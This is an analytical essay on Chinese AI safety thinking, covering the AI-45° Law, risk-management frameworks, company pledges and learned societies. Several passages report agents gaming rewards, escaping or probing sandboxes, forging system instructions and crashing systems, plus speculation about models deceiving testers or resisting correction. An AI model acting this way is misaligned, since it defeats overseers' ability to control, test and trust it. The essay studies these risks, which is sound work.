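In the magazine of China's internet regulator, Zhou Bowen criticised companies for building models first and making them safe afterwards, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). His alternative is the AI-45° Law, which he and three colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory set out in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Under this law, safety should improve in step with capability, so that a developer's successive models follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability.

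Zhou's group restated the law in *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A developer may fall below the diagonal briefly, but staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe. Rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

Suppose a laboratory's first model scores 60 for both capability and safety, which puts it on the diagonal, and its next model scores 80 for capability and 65 for safety. The second model is 15 points below the diagonal. According to the law, the laboratory should now concentrate on safety until that score catches up.

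But suppose evaluators then switch to an easier safety test, and the same model scores 85. The model is now above the diagonal, so the law implies that the laboratory is being too cautious, even though only the test has changed.

Scoring both tests out of 100 does not solve the problem. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests instead of 98% gains one point but makes half as many mistakes. Somebody still has to decide how many points of capability that improvement is worth, because the law does not specify it.

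Equal progress might also not be enough. If each failure of a more capable model can do ten times the damage, the model has to fail a tenth as often just to keep the expected harm the same.

These problems weaken Sun and colleagues' evidence for the law. The researchers plot published scores for leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, and find much higher scores for capability than for safety. They take this as a sign that current safety methods can't keep up, but the safety questions may just be harder. They also report that the gap is widening, which is better evidence as long as the tests stay comparable.

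A newer benchmark also suggests that capability can rise without much gain in safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on how they handle scenarios involving human rights, with separate scores for capability and for avoiding physical and social harm. Three of its comparisons show how much each score changes from a weaker model to a stronger one in the same family. The last column gives the direction of that change on Zhou's graph:

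| Change of model | Capability | Avoiding harm | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 | −7° |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 | 10° |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 | 5° |

All three angles are far below 45°. Different units would change the angles, but the Claude score would still fall. So the "law" is a rule for developers to follow, not a description of how AI develops when left alone. However, the benchmark does not measure loss of control, and a model could handle human-rights questions badly and still obey its operators.

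Zhou's laboratory says it has produced a model that does follow the rule. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that joint training improved both safety and general reasoning, which contradicts the common view that improving one weakens the other. The developers started from a model with strong general abilities, improved those abilities further, and only then trained for capability and safety together. Zhou's slogan calls for making "safe AI" instead of making "AI safe", but this order is closer to the practice he criticises than the slogan suggests. Elmgren likewise sees no obvious fundamental difference from how other developers train leading language models. The result is still useful, because a developer who believes it has less reason to see safety training as a sacrifice of capability. It does not show that the method would work on a system more intelligent than its trainers.

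The state news service Xinhua Silk Road says the law is moving rapidly from concept to practical use, partly because of research on verifying software. But proving a program correct requires an exact statement of what it should do, and nobody has written one for human intentions.

### The Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues also arrange safety techniques in three layers, which they call the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. They take the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks causal reasoning in three steps: noticing that things occur together, predicting what an action will change, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. The layers are:

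- **Approximate alignment:** developers train a model on examples of good answers, or make it "unlearn" dangerous material.
- **Intervenable:** people can examine and correct the system, for instance by rating its answers, studying its internal mechanisms, or using tools that help them supervise work they can't check unaided.
- **Reflectable:** the system examines its own conduct, predicts the consequences of its actions, and keeps revising its understanding of human values.

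Yang and colleagues thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already reached part of the reflectable layer.

Elmgren questions the sorting because unlearning and learning from people's ratings are in different layers, even though unlearning often works through the same kind of further training. He also points out that some entries are research goals rather than techniques developers can already apply. "Scalable oversight" is one example, since nobody yet knows how to supervise a system far more capable than its supervisors.

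Sun and colleagues, from Zhou's group, have since expanded the ladder to five levels and put learning from human ratings at the bottom, with the other forms of approximate alignment. This deals with Elmgren's first objection, but it suggests that the boundaries between layers are largely a matter of judgement. They also divide reflection into three levels, in which a system first imitates safe reasoning, then adapts its own safeguards through experience, and finally proves mathematically that its behaviour is safe.

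A more serious objection is that climbing the ladder transfers control from people to the machine. At the intervenable level, people can halt a system they distrust, but at higher levels they rely increasingly on the system to judge and improve its own safety. Sun and colleagues present reduced dependence on constant supervision as a benefit, and want AI to form its own goals under continual safety supervision. Zhou Zhihua, who wants AI to remain an obedient tool, would presumably see this as the mistake to avoid.

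Sun and colleagues propose that when a system shows behaviour outside tolerable limits, its developers should halt it, redefine the safety margin, and rebuild from a version they have verified. The rest of their method works like mathematical induction. If developers start with a safe system and make sure every upgrade preserves safety, the system will stay safe however capable it becomes. The logic is valid, but all the difficulty is in checking each upgrade, and after a single undetected failure the argument no longer shows that the system is safe.

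Engineers also can't always prove whether a system is safe. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, a 2026 paper in a Chinese computing journal, sorts safety problems by whether any procedure could settle them. At the lowest level, engineers can prove in advance that a system is safe. At the middle level, they can only find out that it is unsafe when something goes wrong. At the highest level, they might never find out that it is unsafe. For example, if "unsafe" means that a system will never hand back control, no amount of waiting can confirm that it is unsafe, because it might still hand back control tomorrow.

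The taxonomy puts current AI below the highest level. It calls for relying less on advance proof and more on controls that operate while a system runs, such as isolation, limited permissions and the ability to undo changes. The last resort would be a kill switch to protect civilisation. All of these controls work better if people can tell when something is wrong, which a deceptive system could prevent.

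### Deception and the motives of a superintelligence

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, warned in June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" when they are intelligent enough. He also asked people to pay attention to existential risks. The quotation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose statements that suggest China would cooperate on AI risks, so the collection can't show how common such views are.

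Yao treats deception as certain, but it may depend on how developers train their models. Intelligence makes deception possible, but a model also needs a goal that deception would serve. If he is right, deception makes the safety axis of Zhou Bowen's graph unreliable. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will earn higher safety scores as its capability rises, so it could follow the graph's diagonal while becoming more dangerous.

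Zeng Yi worries more about what a superintelligence would want. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. In March 2024 he said that a superintelligence would see people the way people see ants.

The comparison with ants explains how a superintelligence could harm people without malice, just as builders can destroy an ants' nest without having anything against ants. But unlike ants, which had no part in designing humans, people will choose what the first superintelligence learns and what its training rewards. Zeng's statement about reasons is consistent with this, since he claims only that nobody has yet found a way to make a superintelligence care about people, not that it must be indifferent to them.

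He still held this view in April 2026, when he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with optimism about the AI-45° Law, because if no known method can make a superintelligence safe, a developer who obeyed the law would have to stop before building one.

Zeng's long-term answer is coexistence. In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he calls for moving from passively preventing risks to actively improving the "symbiosis" of people and machines, though that term describes a goal rather than a way to reach it. He also asks what would happen if a self-evolving AI learned to exploit human limitations to reach its goals. Limits on the machine's behaviour would be a weak defence against that, which helps explain why he wants machines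 to have reasons of their own to protect people.

Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, has long favoured systems that combine people and machines. That July, he warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to *Special Edition*. His warning strengthens the objection that people in such systems can't keep up with the machines.

### Scientists who find the fears premature or misdirected

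Some scientists have doubted that AI will become dangerous any time soon. At a round table that the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* published in July 2017, the scientist Wei Hui said that people seriously underestimate the complexity of human intelligence until they try to simulate it. Liu and colleagues cite Zhang Bo, who wrote in 2018 that real AI was still far away because existing methods had basic flaws and machines needed to understand what they were doing. They also cite the mathematician Xu Zongben, who said in 2020 that autonomous intelligence would take decades of work on problems that were essentially mathematical.

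Wei's argument applies only to copying human intelligence. Xu's forecast may still prove correct, but it does not refute Zeng and Sun's argument that the safeguards may not be ready when strong AI arrives.

Zhang thinks human-level AI is remote but that controlling AI is already an urgent problem. In 2022 he complained that systems already in use were unreliable, and he called their safety "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern".

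*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (roughly, "AI legislation in China: from preventing risk to seeking fit"), a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that "risk anxiety" is in danger of taking over AI regulation. In its account, people treat discrimination, invasion of privacy, job losses and eventual loss of control as if they would all arrive at once, and then demand early, strict rules for everything. The essay argues that this ignores differences between stages of technology, systems, and the settings in which people use them.

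The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between *neng* (能) and *zhi* (智), the two characters that make up the Chinese word for intelligence. They roughly mean the ability to do things and intelligence or judgement. The essay therefore argues that a law should match a system's ability and judgement to its task, instead of working through a list of dangers.

This is sensible advice for regulating a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's loan system, where the task is known and a regulator can say how much judgement it requires. It is a weaker answer to Zeng and Yao, who fear a machine with enormous ability and poor judgement about human interests. Regulators can't match a general system to a task in advance if it chooses its own tasks.

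## How researchers inside AI companies and laboratories treat the risks

People who build China's leading models tend to sound calmer about the risks than Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao. Much of what they said in 2026 became public through interviews with journalists and visiting analysts, who often didn't name them. These interviews show how some practitioners reason, but not how common their views are.

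### What practitioners say

Some engineers at top Chinese laboratories think AI is still too immature to threaten human existence soon, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in September 2026. Researchers in the article also put themselves months or more behind American laboratories. That lag is a weak reason for calm. It matters only if the best American models are close to being dangerous, and in that case a laboratory that trails by months will have equally dangerous ones before long.

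Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, drew a different conclusion from the same lag when he spoke to reporters that month, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*. He said American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too. He also wanted to balance development with managing risk. In the Chinese version of his remarks, reported by the technology site IT Home, he added that people must at least make sure AI does good and not evil.

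Xu is right that some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, so engineers with weaker ones can't study it directly. But they can prepare for a danger without reproducing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account that engineers anywhere could read. Developers who wait to experience such a risk themselves may first encounter it in an accident. Huawei would also benefit commercially from faster development, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models.

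DeepSeek's engineers evidently see some of the risk already. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Korea Times, quotes a recent DeepSeek paper that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder and chief executive, is one of the paper's authors. The word may be less dramatic than it sounds, because security engineers routinely isolate any program they can't vouch for. Still, DeepSeek's engineers would have little reason to use it about agents that always followed instructions.

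Tang Jie of Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, takes powerful AI more seriously than the engineers who think it is far off. According to Mint, he told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", an effort to build AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

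Tang's two promises are compatible only if research into a model's decisions is ready before the model designs its successor. The research could then reveal a dangerous goal before that happens. A budget for safety doesn't guarantee that the company would stop the other project if the research fell behind. Other Chinese companies may be doing similar work under different names. According to The Korea Times, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it.

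Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, who wrote *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* with colleagues, came away from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with different impressions of Chinese safety work. Graylin found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, seldom prioritize loss of control, and see AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several. Triolo saw a major change in thinking since the previous year and a fast-growing community of safety researchers.

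Graylin and Triolo were mostly describing different groups. Graylin was judging companies that sell models, while Triolo's examples are mainly evaluators, standards bodies and governance institutes. The most important of Triolo's examples is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both trains and tests models.

### What companies have promised

Zhipu made the most specific promise when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to publish a plan for keeping risks below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below it.

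*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. It cites a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has since replaced, so it may miss newer documents from China. It still suggests that Zhipu did not publish its plan by February 2025, the deadline in the Seoul commitments.

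In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge coordinated by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public more about their models, and support research on frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to hold back a model above a certain level of risk. The pledge also set no minimum size for the safety teams.

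Outsiders have little chance of checking whether laboratories keep their promises. Alex Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in his newsletter that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, it may have kept its promise to test but not its promise of transparency.

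The industry has since added a promise about misuse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a newer set of commitments under which companies would strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". The paper calls this only "a possible nod" to preventing catastrophic misuse. The clause doesn't specify how dangerous a result would have to be before a company acted on it, and its wording doesn't cover a system that escaped control without anyone abusing it.

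### How the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework works

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a much more detailed procedure, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025 and issued version 2.0 a year later. They offer it as a model for developers, who are not required to adopt it.

A developer who follows it goes through six stages:

1. **Identification.** The developer works out how a model could cause serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents, loss of control or systemic risks, which affect society as a whole.
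2. **Thresholds.** Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to one.
3. **Analysis.** The developer tests the model during development and before release, and keeps watching it afterwards.
4. **Evaluation.** The results put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
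5. **Mitigation.** The developer adds safeguards and tests again until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Governance.** Risk committees and review boards inside the company check that all this happens.

The yellow line comes from the paper on the AI-45° Law. Yang and colleagues wanted only basic testing for models below the line and stricter safety procedures for models above it, so that developers would act before a model's risks became intolerable.

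Biology shows how the stages connect. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, one red line in the 2025 version is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Evaluators look for signs of this with test questions on hazardous knowledge and laboratory work. If the results put the model in the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and authorisation before going ahead. It might verify users' identities, filter their requests and the model's answers, and restrict where customers can use the model. Crossing the red line can lead to limits on releasing the model or developing it further.

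It is hard to tell from a test score whether a model has crossed a red line, because the tests measure what a model can answer, while the red line describes something that happens in the world. A model might score well and still be unable to guide a novice through a difficult experiment, or score badly because it concealed its capabilities. Someone therefore has to judge how much help a model with a given score could provide.

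The companion *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Zhipu (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way to make that judgement. A model crosses the threshold when its dangerous abilities, the people or faults that could trigger harm, and the setting in which it runs together outweigh society's capacity to absorb the damage. The framework gives no formula and calls for a "holistic judgment", so two honest evaluators could put the same model in different zones.

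A model might therefore be acceptable only in countries where companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA. This is awkward for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run in any country, because an attacker can choose a country with poor defences.

Most of the measures meant for the yellow zone also don't work on open-weight models. A developer can't check the identity of someone who runs the model on their own computer, or filter their requests. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user by skill and resources, from ordinary people to organisations comparable to the original developer. But they point out that once a skilled team removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, ordinary users only have to download it.

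They therefore want developers to attack their own models before release. Testers would retrain the model for dangerous tasks and judge it by the most harmful version they could produce. An open model would count as too dangerous at a lower level of ability than one that stays on the company's servers.

Existing safeguards for open models are poor. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone the best of these methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works much better, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

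If an open model's risks are in the yellow zone, the developer should release it in stages or to selected users. Zhipu did this with its GLM-5.3 model, citing the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to repair their software, but the last stage has the same result as publishing everything at once. The choice mattered in this case because Zhipu said in August 2026, according to Mint, that it had matched Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds security flaws automatically.

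In the red zone, the developer should suspend or postpone the release. If evaluators discover the danger only after publication, nobody can recall the copies, and the framework leaves it to hosting platforms and others to limit the damage.

Tse and colleagues also adjust the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well below the frontier needs only a simplified evaluation. This would favour many Chinese developers, who say they are behind. But the comparison could mislead, because filters and account checks restrict access to a closed model's dangerous abilities. An open model of equal or somewhat lower ability could still give criminals something they didn't have before.

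Tse and colleagues adopt the main framework's red line for loss of control, but leave the risk out of their own analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a fair summary of the evidence, but the omission is a gap, because there is a plain reason to expect open release to increase the risk. A company that finds its model resisting correction can shut down its own servers, but it can't stop copies running on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues rely on this same point, that nobody can reverse an open release, throughout their discussion of misuse.

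### What the Shanghai laboratory's tests found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first evaluation under the framework, came out with it in July and covered seven areas of risk. It reports that no model had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research and development. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at changing people's minds.

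If most leading models are in the yellow zone for persuasion, most of their developers ought to be adding safeguards and seeking authorisation under the framework. The laboratory cannot make them do so. Triolo found little public evidence that it has a legal right to examine models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also develops models and runs commercial operations, so it has its own interests at stake when it grades competitors.

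Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) concentrates on five dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. The laboratory made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested how well models persuade one another. It also studied what it calls "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. This is useful because a test before release can't cover an agent that keeps changing afterwards. The laboratory also tried out countermeasures, which it describes as a preliminary path to safe deployment.

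The reassuring result on cyberattacks is out of date. It applied to the models of mid-2025, and within about a year Zhipu was claiming to match a system built to find security flaws. A model's place in the green zone is weak evidence that its successors will be there too, which is why the framework includes repeated tests.

### What companies disclose about reward hacking

Technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026 contain better evidence about risk than their executives' speeches do. Many describe reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. In an example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game. The agent circled in a lagoon, where it kept hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

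The same fault is more serious in an agent that can run programs and use a network. Developers test such agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to separate them from other systems. Colville collected what Chinese developers had reported about their own agents:

| Developer | What it has reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An agent reached the code-sharing site GitHub despite denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems |
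| Xiaomi and Zhipu | Agents used network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test |
| Moonshot | Its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training |
| Alibaba | Its Qwen3.8 model tried to leave the sandbox to get answers |
| MiniMax | Its models gamed their scores on mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots, with nothing reported about sandboxes |

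These reports weaken Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers can't yet perceive the risks. Agents that look for forbidden answers are doing on a small scale what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June 2026 that reward hacking inevitably follows from training a system hard towards an imperfect goal. If they are right, developers can't rely on fixing loopholes one at a time and will need sandboxes that hold even when an agent tries to escape.

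None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or damaging an outsider's systems, and Colville knows of no independent evaluator who has shown an agent doing either. This is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI's agents also started with access that engineers had allowed, through an internal tool for downloading software.

The comparisons between companies are less reliable. Alibaba's researchers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but they were testing a competitor's model alongside their own and did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

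Moonshot had written about its difficulty controlling Kimi K3, but not about any tendency of the model to look for answers outside its sandbox. In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security tested the model in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to a few websites, and the model immediately went to GitHub. It is unclear from Moonshot's papers whether the company didn't see this behaviour in its own tests or saw it and left it out.

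### Why companies publish so little

Having less capable models can explain why an engineer feels calm, but not why a company doesn't publish its test results. A laboratory that found its model harmless would have a good reason to publish. Capability also doesn't explain why Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming about details and MiniMax the most opaque, since both belong to the same national industry and have reported reward hacking.

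Disclosure rules explain more of the silence about accidents. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American law doesn't comprehensively require public disclosure either, and the public first learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Colville thinks the public can rely less on Chinese victims for such news, because their reports go to the state and information about emergencies has become scarcer under Xi.

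The rules can also discourage a company that wants to be open. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from Zhipu's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases. Companies have sound reasons not to publish unrepaired flaws, so this change alone is not a sign of concealment. But the list was also evidence of what the model could do, and outsiders can no longer use it to follow what the model finds.

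Regulation influences what companies study as well as what they publish. Graylin found that the authorities still concentrate on information security and political content, and that developers already see the existing rules as a burden. A company that must pass tests on forbidden topics will pay for those tests first. It may also fear that an alarming result about loss of control would bring new rules. This fear would be hard to document, because a company that withheld a result for this reason would be unlikely to disclose it.

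Several people told Graylin that American export controls make the problem worse, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. Testing does use the same scarce chips as training. But the people who argue this also want the controls lifted, and a company with more chips might use them all to train a larger model. Their argument would be more convincing if a laboratory committed a fixed share of any new computing power to safety tests.

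Chinese AI developers face intense commercial pressure. The Korea Times cites an estimate of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. According to Graylin, ordinary chatbots and text tools earn little there, so developers increasingly depend on sales abroad. A report that an agent had tried to forge instructions could frighten customers. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. It therefore has less to lose from such a report, which is consistent with its greater openness, although one company isn't enough to establish a pattern.

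Qian told the Wall Street Journal, in the article in Mint, that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating effects on society as Americans do. This could explain why a laboratory runs only the tests that rules require or customers request. The researchers may still care about the risks, since most of the large-model workers in CLAI's 2023 survey wanted mandatory rules. Many of them may be waiting for someone else to write those rules.

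## How BAAI and the learned societies set norms

Nobody needs a licence to train a neural network, so a body that wants Chinese AI researchers to follow its rules has to rely on things it can give them or take away, such as a title, a research post or the prestige of a conference. BAAI and the three learned societies that helped with the 2021 survey control many of these. But the clearest case of one of them putting pressure on somebody was a dispute over American sanctions on Huawei rather than AI safety.

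### Who supervises the four bodies

The China Computer Federation (CCF) dates from 1962 and reports 68,000 paying members and 40 technical committees. It describes itself as independent, with no government funding and a board that members elect from more candidates than there are seats.

CCF's charter, which its members' delegates adopted in October 2023, limits that independence. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) supervises CCF's work, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs registers and oversees the organisation. CCF accepts the Party's overall leadership and has an internal Party organisation. Its president, vice-presidents and secretary-general must uphold the Party's line. Changes to the charter take effect only after CAST agrees and the ministry approves them.

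The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the umbrella body for China's scientific societies, and its charter describes it as a people's organisation under Party leadership and a bridge between scientists and the Party and government. In 2019 it issued general rules that give its national societies the duties of serving scientists, innovation, public understanding of science, and decision-making by the Party and government. These duties do not include restraining dangerous research, although a society could present a warning as advice to the government.

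The Chinese Association of Automation (CAA), founded in 1961, is larger than CCF, with over 80,000 individual members, more than 300 member organisations and 63 technical committees. CAST has repeatedly chosen it for a programme to strengthen and reform societies. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) was founded in 1981. It is the only national association in its field on the ministry's register, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member of the Chinese Association*. Dai Qionghai spoke at its annual congress as chairman in October 2021, according to Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021).

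BAAI is a research institute, so it has no members who could vote on its policies or be expelled. Its managers, under chairman Huang Tiejun, can decide directly what its researchers work on. BAAI therefore has more control over a few people than a learned society does, but less claim to speak for people outside it.

CCF's charter allows it to do more than the political clauses suggest. CCF needs CAST's consent for a new charter but not for an ordinary resolution. Delegates can pass a resolution by a simple majority when two-thirds of them attend, so just over a third of all delegates can be enough. Members must carry out CCF's resolutions, and the council can expel anyone who seriously violates the charter. Under the charter, CCF could therefore require its members to report dangerous results from AI tests and expel those who refused. In practice, CAST and the Party would know about such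 a proposal long before a vote, and CCF's leaders would be unlikely to put forward a rule that the government disliked.

### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI's best-known attempt to set norms is the Beijing AI Principles, which it released on 25 May 2019, about six months after its founding. Zeng Yi led the drafting. BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the endorsers at their release. An industry league also endorsed them. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reports that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part in the league, so these companies' support came through a trade body.

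The document has 15 principles, each a few sentences long. Seven concern research and development. Under these, AI should serve humanity and respect people's privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. Researchers should consider the harm their products might do and take "concrete actions" to reduce it. They should keep improving the reliability and controllability of their systems, make them fairer and more transparent, and design them to benefit people whom technology often neglects. They should also set up open platforms so that a few companies don't monopolise data.

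Three principles are for people who use AI. Users should receive training and know enough to operate a system as its designers intended. People affected by a system should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data or stop the service if something unexpected happens.

The five governance principles call for caution about applications that could eliminate many jobs, and for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". They also call for rules that change as AI develops and do not hinder its proper use, and for each field to write more detailed guidelines of its own.

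The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. This clause was unusual for 2019, though it doesn't take a position on whether anyone should build such systems. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) compared the document with the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just issued. TechNode found the OECD's text bland, and credited the Beijing document for separating research, use and governance and acknowledging the risks of AGI.

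Some of the principles conflict. For example, letting anyone download a model that could help an amateur make a weapon would follow the principle of sharing AI's benefits and weakening monopolies. It would also make the model impossible to control, which developers should prevent under another principle. The document does not rank the principles, so a developer can cite whichever suits its business.

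The endorsers took on no enforceable obligations. The document names no body to receive complaints, no date for reporting progress and no penalty. Much of its wording is also too vague to check. For example, researchers should give "sufficient" consideration to risks, but nobody could prove a breach without first deciding how much is sufficient. TechNode complained that concrete steps for implementation were missing. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, compared guidelines from several countries and said the Chinese ones lacked legal enforcement and policy implications, as did guidelines elsewhere.

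Although the Principles are not binding, they can still influence people who want guidance, and some related work did follow their clause on AGI. Within about two years, Zeng had run his survey, and Huang and Gao Wen had published their paper on the risks of AGI. It is doubtful that the Principles prompted this work, since Huang was already interested in the subject. BAAI itself was free to study the risks but has not been a major producer of safety research.

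The Principles may have had more effect through the people behind them. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* lists Huang, Zeng and Zhou Bowen, then at the online retailer JD.com, as members of a state expert committee that issued its own governance principles the following month. BAAI has also joined a committee on AI security governance at the China Cyberspace Security Association. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* reports that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei were among its initiators and that it began with 58 member organisations. BAAI can raise concerns there, but it has little power to make so many members, several of them large companies, act on them.

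### CAAI's ethics committee

CAAI chose Chen Xiaoping, director of the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, to write ethics guidelines. It appointed him in 2018 to set up a professional committee for AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019). His laboratory had made KeJia, a service robot that won several international awards, and Jia Jia, a realistic humanoid. The committee held its first conference in 2018 and planned to meet again in May 2019.

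Chen's reasons concerned machines about to enter everyday use. In Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019), he said that AI differs from other technologies because many of its applications could be autonomous. In South China Morning Post's *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*, he said that AI in China had reached the point where guidelines were necessary to deal with potential risks. In these interviews he was thinking about a nearer future than Zeng, whose principles named superintelligence.

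An argument for putting a practitioner in charge comes from Daly and colleagues, who distinguish ethicists who work closely with engineers from those who keep their distance. Ethicists who work with an organisation can influence what it does but have to be narrow and pragmatic, while those at a distance can make radical demands but usually have hardly any effect. Daly and colleagues prefer closeness. They also advise ethicists not to lay down universal rules about right and wrong, because people resent such rules and tend to do the opposite.

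Chen's committee fits that advice well. Roboticists are more likely to listen to a colleague who has shipped robots than to a philosopher, and the colleague would know which precautions were feasible. The advice works for problems that engineers can reduce gradually, such as a household robot that bumps into people. It is much less suitable for loss of control, where the important question is whether developers must stop at some point. An ethics committee that avoids firm rules can't set a stopping point, and members who build autonomous machines have an obvious reason not to try.

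The guidelines the committee was asked to draft have no force until the association adopts them and attaches a consequence to ignoring them. CAAI could attach one through its list of recommended conferences, which sorts international meetings into classes A, B and C. Among conferences on AI in general, class A contains AAAI and IJCAI, two of the oldest in the field, the specialist conference UAI, and CICAI, which CAAI runs itself. AISTATS, a respected conference on AI and statistics, is in class B.

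Such a list matters to researchers when a university or employer counts publications by class. A young scientist who needs a class A paper will write what class A conferences accept. CAAI can raise a conference's standing by moving it up the list, and it has given its own conference the highest rank. It could also reserve class A for conferences that require authors to describe the possible dangers of their work. The list gives each conference's name, publisher and web address but sets no such condition.

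### Titles, events and standards

The China Computer Federation (CCF) has more ways to reward its members. Its grades run from student member through professional, senior and distinguished member to fellow. Under membership rules hosted by Peking University, fellows must have made a major invention or an important contribution to the field. At least five distinguished members or fellows, including two fellows, must support a nomination before a selection committee votes. Candidates must normally be distinguished members who have belonged to CCF for five years, but members of the national academies are exempt from both conditions.

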